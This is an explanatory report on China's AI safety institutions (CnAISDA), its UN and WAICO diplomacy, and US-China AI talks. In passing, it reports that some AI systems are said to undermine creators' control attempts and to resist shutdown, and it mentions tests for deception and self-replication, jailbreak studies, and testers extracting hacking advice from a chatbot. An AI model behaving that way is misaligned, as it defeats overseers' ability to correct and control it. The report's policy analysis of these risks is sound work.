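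### Why China wanted an institute

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, during the AI summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. China attended and signed the closing declaration. In May 2024 a group of governments that did not include China agreed in Seoul to build a network of such institutes. The Biden administration then prepared to host the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November.

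ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, written before CnAISDA existed, observed that Beijing often calls for the United Nations to lead on AI governance but has clearly preferred to keep its seat at smaller, Western-led meetings too. According to Sheehan, foreign AI policy contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts worried about AI safety then pressed the government to create one.

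Sheehan's account comes from private conversations. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) mentions other possible reasons for China's absence from the network. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and still not being invited. Both fit what Sheehan heard, since nobody had promised China a place.

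Several groups wanted the role. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. In September 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a United Nations audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's eventual Chinese name. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy were also competing to own the new body, but does not say which.

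The government settled the contest by combining existing institutions in an association, so it did not have to choose a winner. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes from existing organisations. But the decision came too late for the network's first meeting in San Francisco, which was held with ten members and without China, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. CnAISDA debuted three months later, on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris.

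### Members and leading figures

| Member | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | CnAISDA's address and phone number, many of its leading experts, and institutes for AI policy, computer science and international security |
| Peking University | Academic expertise |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Technical research, a major annual conference, and experience of testing models with Singapore |
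| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests for extreme risks |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Help with organising the Paris launch |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng's research on AI ethics and safety |
| CAICT | Safety tests, standards and links with companies |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Links with industry associations |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory does the work closest to that of foreign safety institutes. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, with warning levels and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. They tested 18 models against it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the laboratory used Inspect, evaluation software written by the British institute.

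CCID is the least obvious member because it had played little part in international discussions of AI. Like CAICT, it belongs to the industry ministry (MIIT). It coordinates more than 20 industry organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent industry's interests in a group that would otherwise lean towards safety.

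CnAISDA had not announced a director by its launch. Its website listed ten experts without explaining their roles. The best-known people around it are:

- **Andrew Yao**, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".
- **Xue Lan**, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and advises the State Council. He also chaired the science ministry committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms.
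- **Fu Ying**, a former vice foreign minister who leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. She became CnAISDA's main public voice, although Singer and colleagues did not find her on its website.
- **Zeng Yi**, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, one of the local institutes that did not become members.

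### Legal standing and resources

CnAISDA is not formally part of the government. Fu wrote at its launch that it had government support. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the first official to confirm this publicly was Huo Fupeng, who directs a research centre at the planning agency, NDRC, in a July 2025 speech. The speech is consistent with Sheehan's report that CnAISDA is under NDRC but does not prove it, because Huo spoke of support from "the government", not of control by NDRC.

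In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its website was only in English. The same three researchers repeated these findings in AI Frontiers that October. CnAISDA may have acquired some resources since then, but in July 2026 I-AIIG still described it as a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue, and listed the same eight founders.

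CnAISDA also has no mandate to test models for the government and no formal part in chatbot registration. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory run tests under their own names rather than CnAISDA's. CnAISDA is not the institute for testing advanced models that some observers expected after the Party leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in July 2024.

CnAISDA's English and Chinese names suggest that it addresses two audiences, since "safety" comes first in English and "development" in Chinese. The English version of the proposal it presented in Paris also calls for scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence, while the Chinese version mentions only early warning about such systems. Setting thresholds is a stronger commitment because outsiders can check whether a model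 has crossed them.

Both versions say that the world should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. This is hard to reconcile with Fu's defence of open-source AI in an article she published the day after the launch. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Transparency helps with accidental flaws, but it does not help anyone recall a dangerous model.

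### What it has done since Paris

CnAISDA's most prominent event so far was a three-hour plenary at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It was the first main session at the conference to focus explicitly on AI safety. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, as well as Yao, Xue and a vice mayor of Shanghai. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could use advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

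At the plenary, CnAISDA also released a new version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024. The companies now promised to assess the risk of abuse in "high-risk scenarios" and to take part in international safety discussions. But the new text no longer named agents and robots, and it did not define the "frontier" risks that companies should prevent. The new version was therefore broader than the first but harder to hold companies to.

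It is unclear how many companies accepted the changes. Concordia AI reports that the commitments' website added five signatories, including the phone maker Honor and the telecommunications company ZTE, which would bring the total to 22. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek, one of the original 17, was absent from the second round. The website probably carried over the earlier signatures, so the total may overstate support for the new text. The site also summarised 43 ways of carrying out the commitments, but had little information on what any individual company did.

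CnAISDA was less visible in 2026. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke for China at the AI summit in India in February. I-AIIG (2026) reports that officials from the science and foreign ministries and an expert from Tsinghua attended, but does not mention CnAISDA. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Washington-area think tank IAPS, describes a smaller delegation than in Paris, with fewer speeches and announcements. CnAISDA's lack of a visible role may therefore reflect China's modest effort at the summit more than a loss of standing.

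On 18 July 2026 CnAISDA returned to the Shanghai conference and held a closed-door evening meeting on testing and standards for frontier AI and critical infrastructure. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. Yao presented his team's work on automated testing and named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a maturity model for AI safety.

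The participants also discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards and what safety institutes should do. Both subjects are useful for an organisation that wants to work with foreign institutes, but I-AIIG does not name any foreign institute among the participants or report a joint test or agreement.

### Still outside the network

The network that China had hoped to join changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members that met in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea,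 Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

China met the condition its foreign contacts had described but still did not become a member. It is unclear whether it applied or whether members objected. India is not a member either, although it announced its own institute in January 2025, so China's absence does not necessarily mean the members singled it out.

The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on good testing practice. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. Chinese testers can read it, but China was not among the members that agreed on it.

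Foreign institutes can still work with CnAISDA's members individually. Singapore has tested models with BAAI, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations. Cooperation with Americans is harder because the United States put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025, which restricts trade and technology transfers. Non-commercial contact remains legal, but AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage it because the limits on technical AI work are unclear.

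### Compared with the British institute

CnAISDA calls itself China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Britain's version, now called the AI Security Institute, shows how much that leaves out.

| Function | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Research organisation inside the science and technology department | Association of existing institutions, formally outside the government |
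| Leadership | Two directors | No director named at launch |
| Budget | £66 million a year | None of its own found in 2025 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | None of its own found in 2025 |
| Testing | Tests leading models before and after release | None; some members run their own tests |
| Research | Own research and more than £15 million in grants | Left to members |
| Advice to government | Official duty | Mostly through its experts' other positions |
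| International work | Coordinates the network of institutes | Speaks for China to foreign institutes, from outside the network |
| Power to block a model | None | None |

The figures for Britain come from the AI Security Institute's own description of its work in mid-2026. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became vice-chair that September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

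The biggest difference is in testing. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access. It published its findings six days after the announcement. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, also reports that the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute shares such results with companies so they can fix the weaknesses. CnAISDA would have to ask one of its members to do such testing.

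Like CnAISDA, the British institute has no regulatory power, and it depends on companies for access. The Star reports that its researchers are not told how leading models are trained, although the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. Unlike CnAISDA, which has to rely on what its members know, the British institute can find out for itself what a model can do and tell ministers.

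The British institute also has an official route to the top of government. In October 2026 it announced measures against AI risks with the Cabinet Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. At the end of November its directors wrote an open letter to the prime minister, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

### Influence or diplomatic display

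Supporters of the Chinese model argue that a loose network can achieve more than its resources suggest, because it puts respected scientists close to people in power. Singer and colleagues see a possible sign of this in the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. CnAISDA had proposed early warnings two months earlier in Paris.

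Although the timing is suggestive, the leadership had other sources of advice. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo and a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is not among the CnAISDA leaders that AI Frontiers lists. Xue and Fu also had government connections long before 2025, and Xi had publicly praised Yao's work in 2024. CnAISDA therefore more likely draws influence from its experts than gives them much they did not already have.

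The case for calling CnAISDA a diplomatic front is stronger. China created it after foreigners set a condition for an invitation. China also launched it abroad and gave it a website that many Chinese officials would struggle to use. Even Singer and colleagues, who are broadly hopeful about it, think the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions. Sheehan describes a wider pattern in which the Chinese best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, while those with power have little experience of such talks.

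The network structure also makes it harder to resolve members' disagreements about which risks matter most. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models for deception and self-replication, whereas CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority in 2025. An institute with a director could choose between these views or commission research to settle the question, but CnAISDA has no obvious way to do either. A foreign partner could therefore hear different answers depending on which members it met.

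But "front" is unfair to the people involved if it implies that they are only pretending to be concerned. Yao, Xue and Fu all signed a statement in Shanghai in July 2025 warning that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Foreign researchers can learn much from such people and compare testing methods with their institutions. A government that wants China to test a particular model, or keep it off the market, would instead have to talk to CAC or NDRC.

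### The forecast that WAICO would replace it

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has not replaced CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Geopolitechs had predicted in September 2025, when WAICO was still a Chinese proposal, that it would. WAICO's founding members signed its agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and CnAISDA held its evening meeting there two days later. I-AIIG's report on that meeting still describes CnAISDA as representing China in exchanges with foreign safety institutes.

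WAICO would also be an awkward replacement because it could not represent China alone. It is an intergovernmental organisation whose founders include Russia, Brazil and Pakistan, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that its leadership and governance were still unsettled after the signing.

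Geopolitechs was more accurate about where China would direct its diplomatic effort. Xi Jinping spoke at the conference where WAICO began, and the UN secretary-general attended the signing, while CnAISDA met in private.

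## China at the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's official position is that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance. In July 2026 China also founded an intergovernmental organisation outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) leads China's work on both and presents WAICO as support for the UN, but some foreign analysts expect WAICO to become a rival.

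### China's claims, from 2023 to 2025

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, in October 2023, two weeks before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In it, China supports talks at the UN on an international institution for AI, claims an equal right for every country to develop and use the technology, and opposes "exclusive groups" that hold others back. The initiative also calls for AI to stay under human control and for testing based on levels of risk. SESEC traces WAICO to two of the initiative's principles, respect for national sovereignty and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN.

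In 2024 China made the equality claim at the UN General Assembly. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity building, which means helping poorer countries get the skills, data and computing power to use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March. Neither resolution is binding, which made it easier for the two rivals to support each other's texts.

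Foreign minister Wang Yi followed with an action plan on capacity building in September 2024, and in December China and Zambia set up a "Group of Friends" at the UN to promote the subject. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the group has since held a second meeting.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 covers safety in more detail. According to Concordia AI, the plan's 13 proposals include shared platforms for safety tests, a global framework for sharing information about threats, ways to trace misuse, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. Countries would recognise one another's test results, so a developer that passed a test in China might not have to repeat it in Brazil. This would work only if both countries tested for the same dangers, and China's registration test for chatbots does not require questions about cyberattacks or weapons. The organisers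 of the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued the plan under the conference's name, not the central government's, and no government body has publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out.

Four claims recur in these texts. Each asks something different of other states, and Chinese policy fits none of them perfectly.

| Claim | What it asks of other states | Difficulty in China's own policy |
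|---|---|---|
| The UN should be at the centre | Negotiate where every country has a seat, not in smaller groups of allies | WAICO is outside the UN |
| All countries have an equal right to develop AI | Share technology, training and computing power | The export controls drafted in October 2026 would require licences for some closed models |
| No exclusive technology blocs | Drop export controls on chips and stop recruiting allies to join them | The same draft offers WAICO members extra help |
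| AI must stay under human control | Adopt laws, monitoring and emergency plans | Chatbot registration does not test for loss of control |

The first three claims are directed mainly at the United States and its allies. Human control matters just as much for China, since Chinese companies also build advanced models. But compliance would be hard to check, because a government could say it had complied after passing a law or requiring an off switch, and neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 plan provides for inspections.

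### Xi's speech in July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke at the Shanghai conference. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, notes that it was his first in-person appearance there. Near the start of his speech, he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines".

The speech is important for safety because Xi explicitly mentioned "loss of control" (失控). In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of the risk in relation to AI specifically. He had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but in a discussion of future technologies in general.

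Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks. The standards committee, TC260, uses the same Chinese terms for the inherent and derivative risks in its framework. Xi called for new laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

Analysts disagree about how much this reveals. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a subtle but real shift, because leaders used to mention safety last or only in passing. Lu thinks this is because Chinese models are now close to the frontier, which makes the risks less remote and gives Beijing a reason to address foreign concerns. Arcesati, who is more cautious, points out that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. She doubts that the leaders are worried about the same failures as foreign safety researchers.

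*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from Shanghai for both views. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators defined safety as security and control of information. He concludes that proposals about loss of control over AI are unlikely to gain support in China, and that cooperation against criminals who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks is more likely to succeed. Paul Triolo quotes a leading AI safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

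Both could be right, because regulators mostly apply existing rules, while a leader's speech influences the rules they write next. In September, TC260 listed resistance to shutdown among the faults of existing models, which supports Lu's reading, though binding rules have not yet followed.

Xi's offers to developing countries were more concrete than his remarks on safety. According to Graylin, he promised 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) writes in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that he also offered a weather warning system that uses AI. The training places average about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, which is a small number for a programme meant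 to close a global gap.

### The foreign ministry and other bodies abroad

The head of the MFA's Department of Arms Control is also the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs. This makes historical sense because arms control diplomats represent China in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where China submitted position papers on military AI in 2021 and on AI ethics in 2022. Their treaty experience would be valuable if governments negotiated limits on dangerous systems. It is less relevant to WAICO, which deals only with civilian AI and will mostly organise training and technology projects.

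The MFA therefore needs other ministries to supply much of what it offers abroad. At a ministerial meeting during the 2025 Shanghai conference, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help design the new organisation, while the science minister, Yin Hejun, spoke about scientific cooperation. A year later the planning agency, NDRC, published its plan for international cooperation on AI, and the cyberspace regulator, CAC, published an initiative on the global governance of AI agents. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina notes that CAC's text has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". CAC was thus applying the MFA's language on sovereignty to agents, for which it was already writing domestic policy.

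CAC also has its own international venue, the World Internet Conference, which has met in Wuzhen since 2014. In 2022 it became an international organisation whose members are companies, institutions and individuals rather than states. It published an expert report on frontier AI in 2025. The conference lets CAC reach foreign experts without going through the MFA, though a report by experts does not commit CAC to any rule.

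### Four summits

China has attended all four global AI summits in the series that began at Bletchley Park, usually sending an official from the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) or someone more senior.

| Summit | China's representative | Main document | Did China sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Bletchley Declaration | Yes |
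| Seoul, May 2024 | A delegation at the ministers' session | Seoul Ministerial Statement | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | New Delhi Declaration | Yes |

The Seoul statement was the most demanding of the four on extreme risks, because its signatories agreed to work on thresholds for severe danger. China may not have signed because it did not want to accept such thresholds, or only because it had little part in drafting them. A refusal to sign is weak evidence, since the United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris.

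Zhang was by far the most senior of these representatives, and China used the Paris summit to launch its association of AI safety institutions, CnAISDA. Since then the summits have moved away from safety. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, criticises Western countries for this change and cites the new names of the British and American safety institutes. This criticism would be more convincing if China had pressed for more attention to safety, but its delegation to New Delhi was small and made few announcements.

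### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI and its effects. At the Global Dialogue, governments and other groups discuss AI policy.

Two of the panel's members are Chinese: Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. Members serve as individuals, so neither speaks for the government. The United States voted against the panel's appointment in February 2026, which made it easier for China to present itself as the defender of the UN process.

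The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the Shanghai conference. Participants, who had sent in more than 1,500 submissions, discussed the panel's preliminary findings. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Graylin and colleagues report that most groups outside government ranked safety first, while governments prioritized capacity building. China's emphasis on development therefore reflects what many governments want, though it also suits Chinese companies.

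Neither body can make binding rules. Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out that UN members are not discussing an AI treaty. So for now China can support a central role for the UN without accepting new limits on its companies.

A stronger UN role is possible. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps connected to the UN. That agency inspects nuclear facilities, so a close equivalent for AI would require China to let outsiders examine its models. They expressed this support in private conversations, and it is not government policy.

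### WAICO's founding agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, though CEIAS credits Xi with the idea. A short announcement in official media then gave the organisation three aims: cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI and coordinated governance. Xi promoted the proposal abroad that autumn, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* still found details sparse.

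Earlier in the month WAICO was proposed, China and the other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, had adopted a declaration on AI. According to Yao et al., the leaders rejected fragmentation and duplication in global AI governance and wanted the UN to remain central. WAICO risks adding to that duplication, although its founders promise to work towards convergence with the UN.

Guterres attended the signing on 16 July 2026 and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His attendance signalled UN support for WAICO, although it is not a UN agency.

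Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. Its purposes are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and deal with AI's risks. To achieve this, WAICO is to:

- match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it;
- train people and support research, including work on open-source AI;
- align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
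- cooperate with the UN and other international organisations.

None of these functions gives WAICO the power to inspect a company or stop the release of a model. It would have to contribute to safety through shared standards, training or advice.

WAICO has two organs, a Council of all members that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects a chair at its annual plenary session, taking geographical balance into account. It can create working groups and admit non-member states and international organisations as observers.

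The Council needs two-thirds of all members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can pass a decision. With 38 full WAICO members, for example, the quorum would be 26, and if only those 26 attended and all voted, 18 votes would be enough. China has one vote, like every other member, and no veto in the rules Magliveras describes, so on paper the other members could outvote it.

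The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, which worries Magliveras. With three members, the quorum would be two, and both would have to agree because decisions need a two-thirds majority. Magliveras's calculation that a single vote could carry a decision is therefore wrong. But the wider worry is justified, since two governments could make the first decisions for an organisation that many more have signed up to.

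Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which sorts countries into classes. The Council can also consider members' level of development and ability to pay. WAICO may earn money from joint projects and accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these contributions, and they may not distort the organisation's purposes.

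The amounts that members contribute will matter more than the voting rules if most members are poor. A government that pays for most of the training courses can influence what they teach without winning a vote. The agreement does not prevent China from becoming the main donor, and China, as host, already has a strong interest in WAICO's success.

### How far WAICO had got by December 2026

Twenty-nine countries signed on the first day, and eight more had joined by early August. Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed on 31 July in the presence of assistant foreign minister Liu Bin, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a notice from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. In November the MFA said there were 38 founding members.

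These countries have signed the agreement, but most still have to ratify it. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified it on 6 November. Three days later, MFA spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was the first country to ratify and would press ahead with getting WAICO into operation, Xinhua reported. At that point the agreement needed two more ratifications to enter into force, and China still described the organisation as in preparation.

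SESEC lists the first 37 signatories: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). It cites a Chinese estimate that the signatories cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. These totals include China, with about 1.4 billion people, and Russia, the largest country by area, so they are a weak measure of WAICO's appeal to other countries.

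No major Western democracy has signed. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, three BRICS members with AI ambitions, are also not among the 37 signatories that SESEC names. Kenya belongs both to WAICO and to the international network of AI safety institutes that includes Britain and the United States, so for Kenya, joining WAICO did not mean choosing between China and the West.

### A voice for the excluded or a channel for influence

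The argument for WAICO starts from the fact that most of its members have no leading AI company and no seat in the smaller groups where rich countries discuss standards. Yao et al. warn that developing countries could remain suppliers of data, buyers of foreign products and followers of rules made by others. Costigan thinks China's offer of protection against exclusion probably matters a good deal to such countries, regardless of how officials in Washington view it.

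American policy has helped China make this case. In CEIAS's collection, Blablová argues that sudden changes in Washington's rules on foreign access to advanced models can make China look like the steadier partner. But she wrote this in August, two months before China proposed export controls on its own AI, and a government choosing a supplier today has reason to worry about both countries' restrictions.

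WAICO has so far offered less than its Chinese supporters consider necessary. Yao et al. argue that effective cooperation must go beyond short courses and equipment sales to build local computing power, models in less common languages and tools for testing safety. Xi's training places may be useful, but they are closer to the kind of help that Yao et al. find insufficient. Blablová sees WAICO mainly as a way to group projects China already runs with individual countries.

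Critics expect Chinese influence to spread through these projects. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that institutions shape accepted practice by training officials, setting standards and building networks. WAICO's members could learn Chinese approaches there, including state control of online information, and promote them elsewhere, without WAICO having to replace the UN or Western bodies. Caster considers Serbia's membership a warning to Europe.

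The founding agreement gives critics some support, since aligning members' rules and technical standards is one of WAICO's stated functions. The draft export controls are perhaps stronger evidence, because the extra help proposed for WAICO members would give countries a practical reason to join and keep good relations with Beijing.

Malaysia, a founding member, shows why the two views are hard to separate. Yao et al. praise it as the first South-East Asian country with a complete "sovereign" AI system. A Malaysian company runs part of the infrastructure on Chinese chips with DeepSeek's open-source models, and a national laboratory has adapted models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Malaysia controls its data and can keep running the models it has downloaded. But it depends on Chinese suppliers for new chips and better models, and its engineers will get used to Chinese tools. This happened without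 WAICO, which supports Blablová's suggestion that norms may spread more through infrastructure than through documents.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China also sees WAICO as an attempt to compete with the United States and get developing countries to use Chinese technology. But she notes in DigiChina's collection that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been particularly successful, and she wants to see a broader range of members before she accepts that this one is making progress. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, doubts influence will bring profit, because Chinese companies cannot charge much for models that anyone can download.

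Graylin concludes that the critics are right about China's intentions and the supporters are right about the substance of the work. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status and connect WAICO's programmes with the proposed UN fund. This seems sensible while the organisation is still being set up, because outsiders could ask for open competition between suppliers and for courses that cover more than Chinese products. Such changes would be harder once WAICO had staff, contracts and established routines.

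China's promises to respect other countries' choices also have a political limit. Costigan gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters to reduce its dependence on Chinese technology. Beijing's texts defend cultural diversity in AI, but she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project.

Safety depends heavily on what the matching service supplies. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, and suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter tests. A hospital in Zambia or Laos that gets a model through WAICO may have no local institute to check it. The Council could require suppliers to publish safety results before it lists their models, but the agreement does not oblige it to.

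## Government talks on AI between China and the United States

The United States has not joined WAICO, and China does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. The two governments have twice set up direct talks on AI risk. The first attempt, under President Joe Biden, led to one meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and a shared position on nuclear weapons that November. The second, under Donald Trump, began in Beijing in May 2026. It has produced a dialogue led by economic officials and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it has not limited what either country's companies may build.

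### The Geneva meeting and the nuclear statement

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, but the two sides' summaries differed. According to the American summary, the talks would address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the Chinese summary was vaguer and listed AI with counter-narcotics and other subjects for cooperation. Carnegie also advised Washington to track Chinese ministries' competing approaches to AI.

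Six Chinese bodies took part in the Geneva meeting on 14 May 2024. The foreign ministry's (MFA) North American and Oceanian department led the delegation, which also included the science ministry (MOST), the planning agency (NDRC), the cyberspace regulator (CAC), the industry ministry (MIIT) and the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. As far as Sheehan knows, the American delegation came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Neither list includes a military body.

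The agenda covered the technological risks of AI, its international governance and other issues of concern to each side. Both governments called the exchange constructive, but each publicly reported only its own complaint. The White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the MFA said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives a harsher account. McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, writes that the United States sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about controls on AI chips. The MFA's own summary supports the claim that China complained. The claim that it sent diplomats is harder to judge, because four of the six Chinese bodies regulate AI, plan research or set standards, but may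 still have sent officials who handle foreign contacts instead of technical specialists.

The two sides never held a second round of talks. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment still allows AI in systems that support that decision, so an early-warning system could use it to interpret radar data, for example. The statement doesn't provide for inspections, so each country has to trust the other to comply.

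*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing this agreement. That is plausible but hard to prove, because neither government's summary of the Geneva talks mentions nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed extending the commitment to other nuclear powers, including Russia, and adding detailed methods for assessing risks.

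### From Beijing to Shenzhen in 2026

After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, MFA spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at the time, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed the plan informally, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

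Bessent said the talks could start within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", a term that includes terrorists and criminal groups. The Chinese announcement gave neither an aim nor a date. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader agenda when he called for a "race to the top" on safety.

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, about 18 weeks after the visit, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Vice premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence on AI in its text. Bessent told reporters that the talks had focused on trade and AI and that the two sides would meet again,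 but gave no details, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

Four days later the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) called this the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The qualifier matters because the two governments had already held their first AI dialogue in Geneva. None of these accounts gives an agenda.

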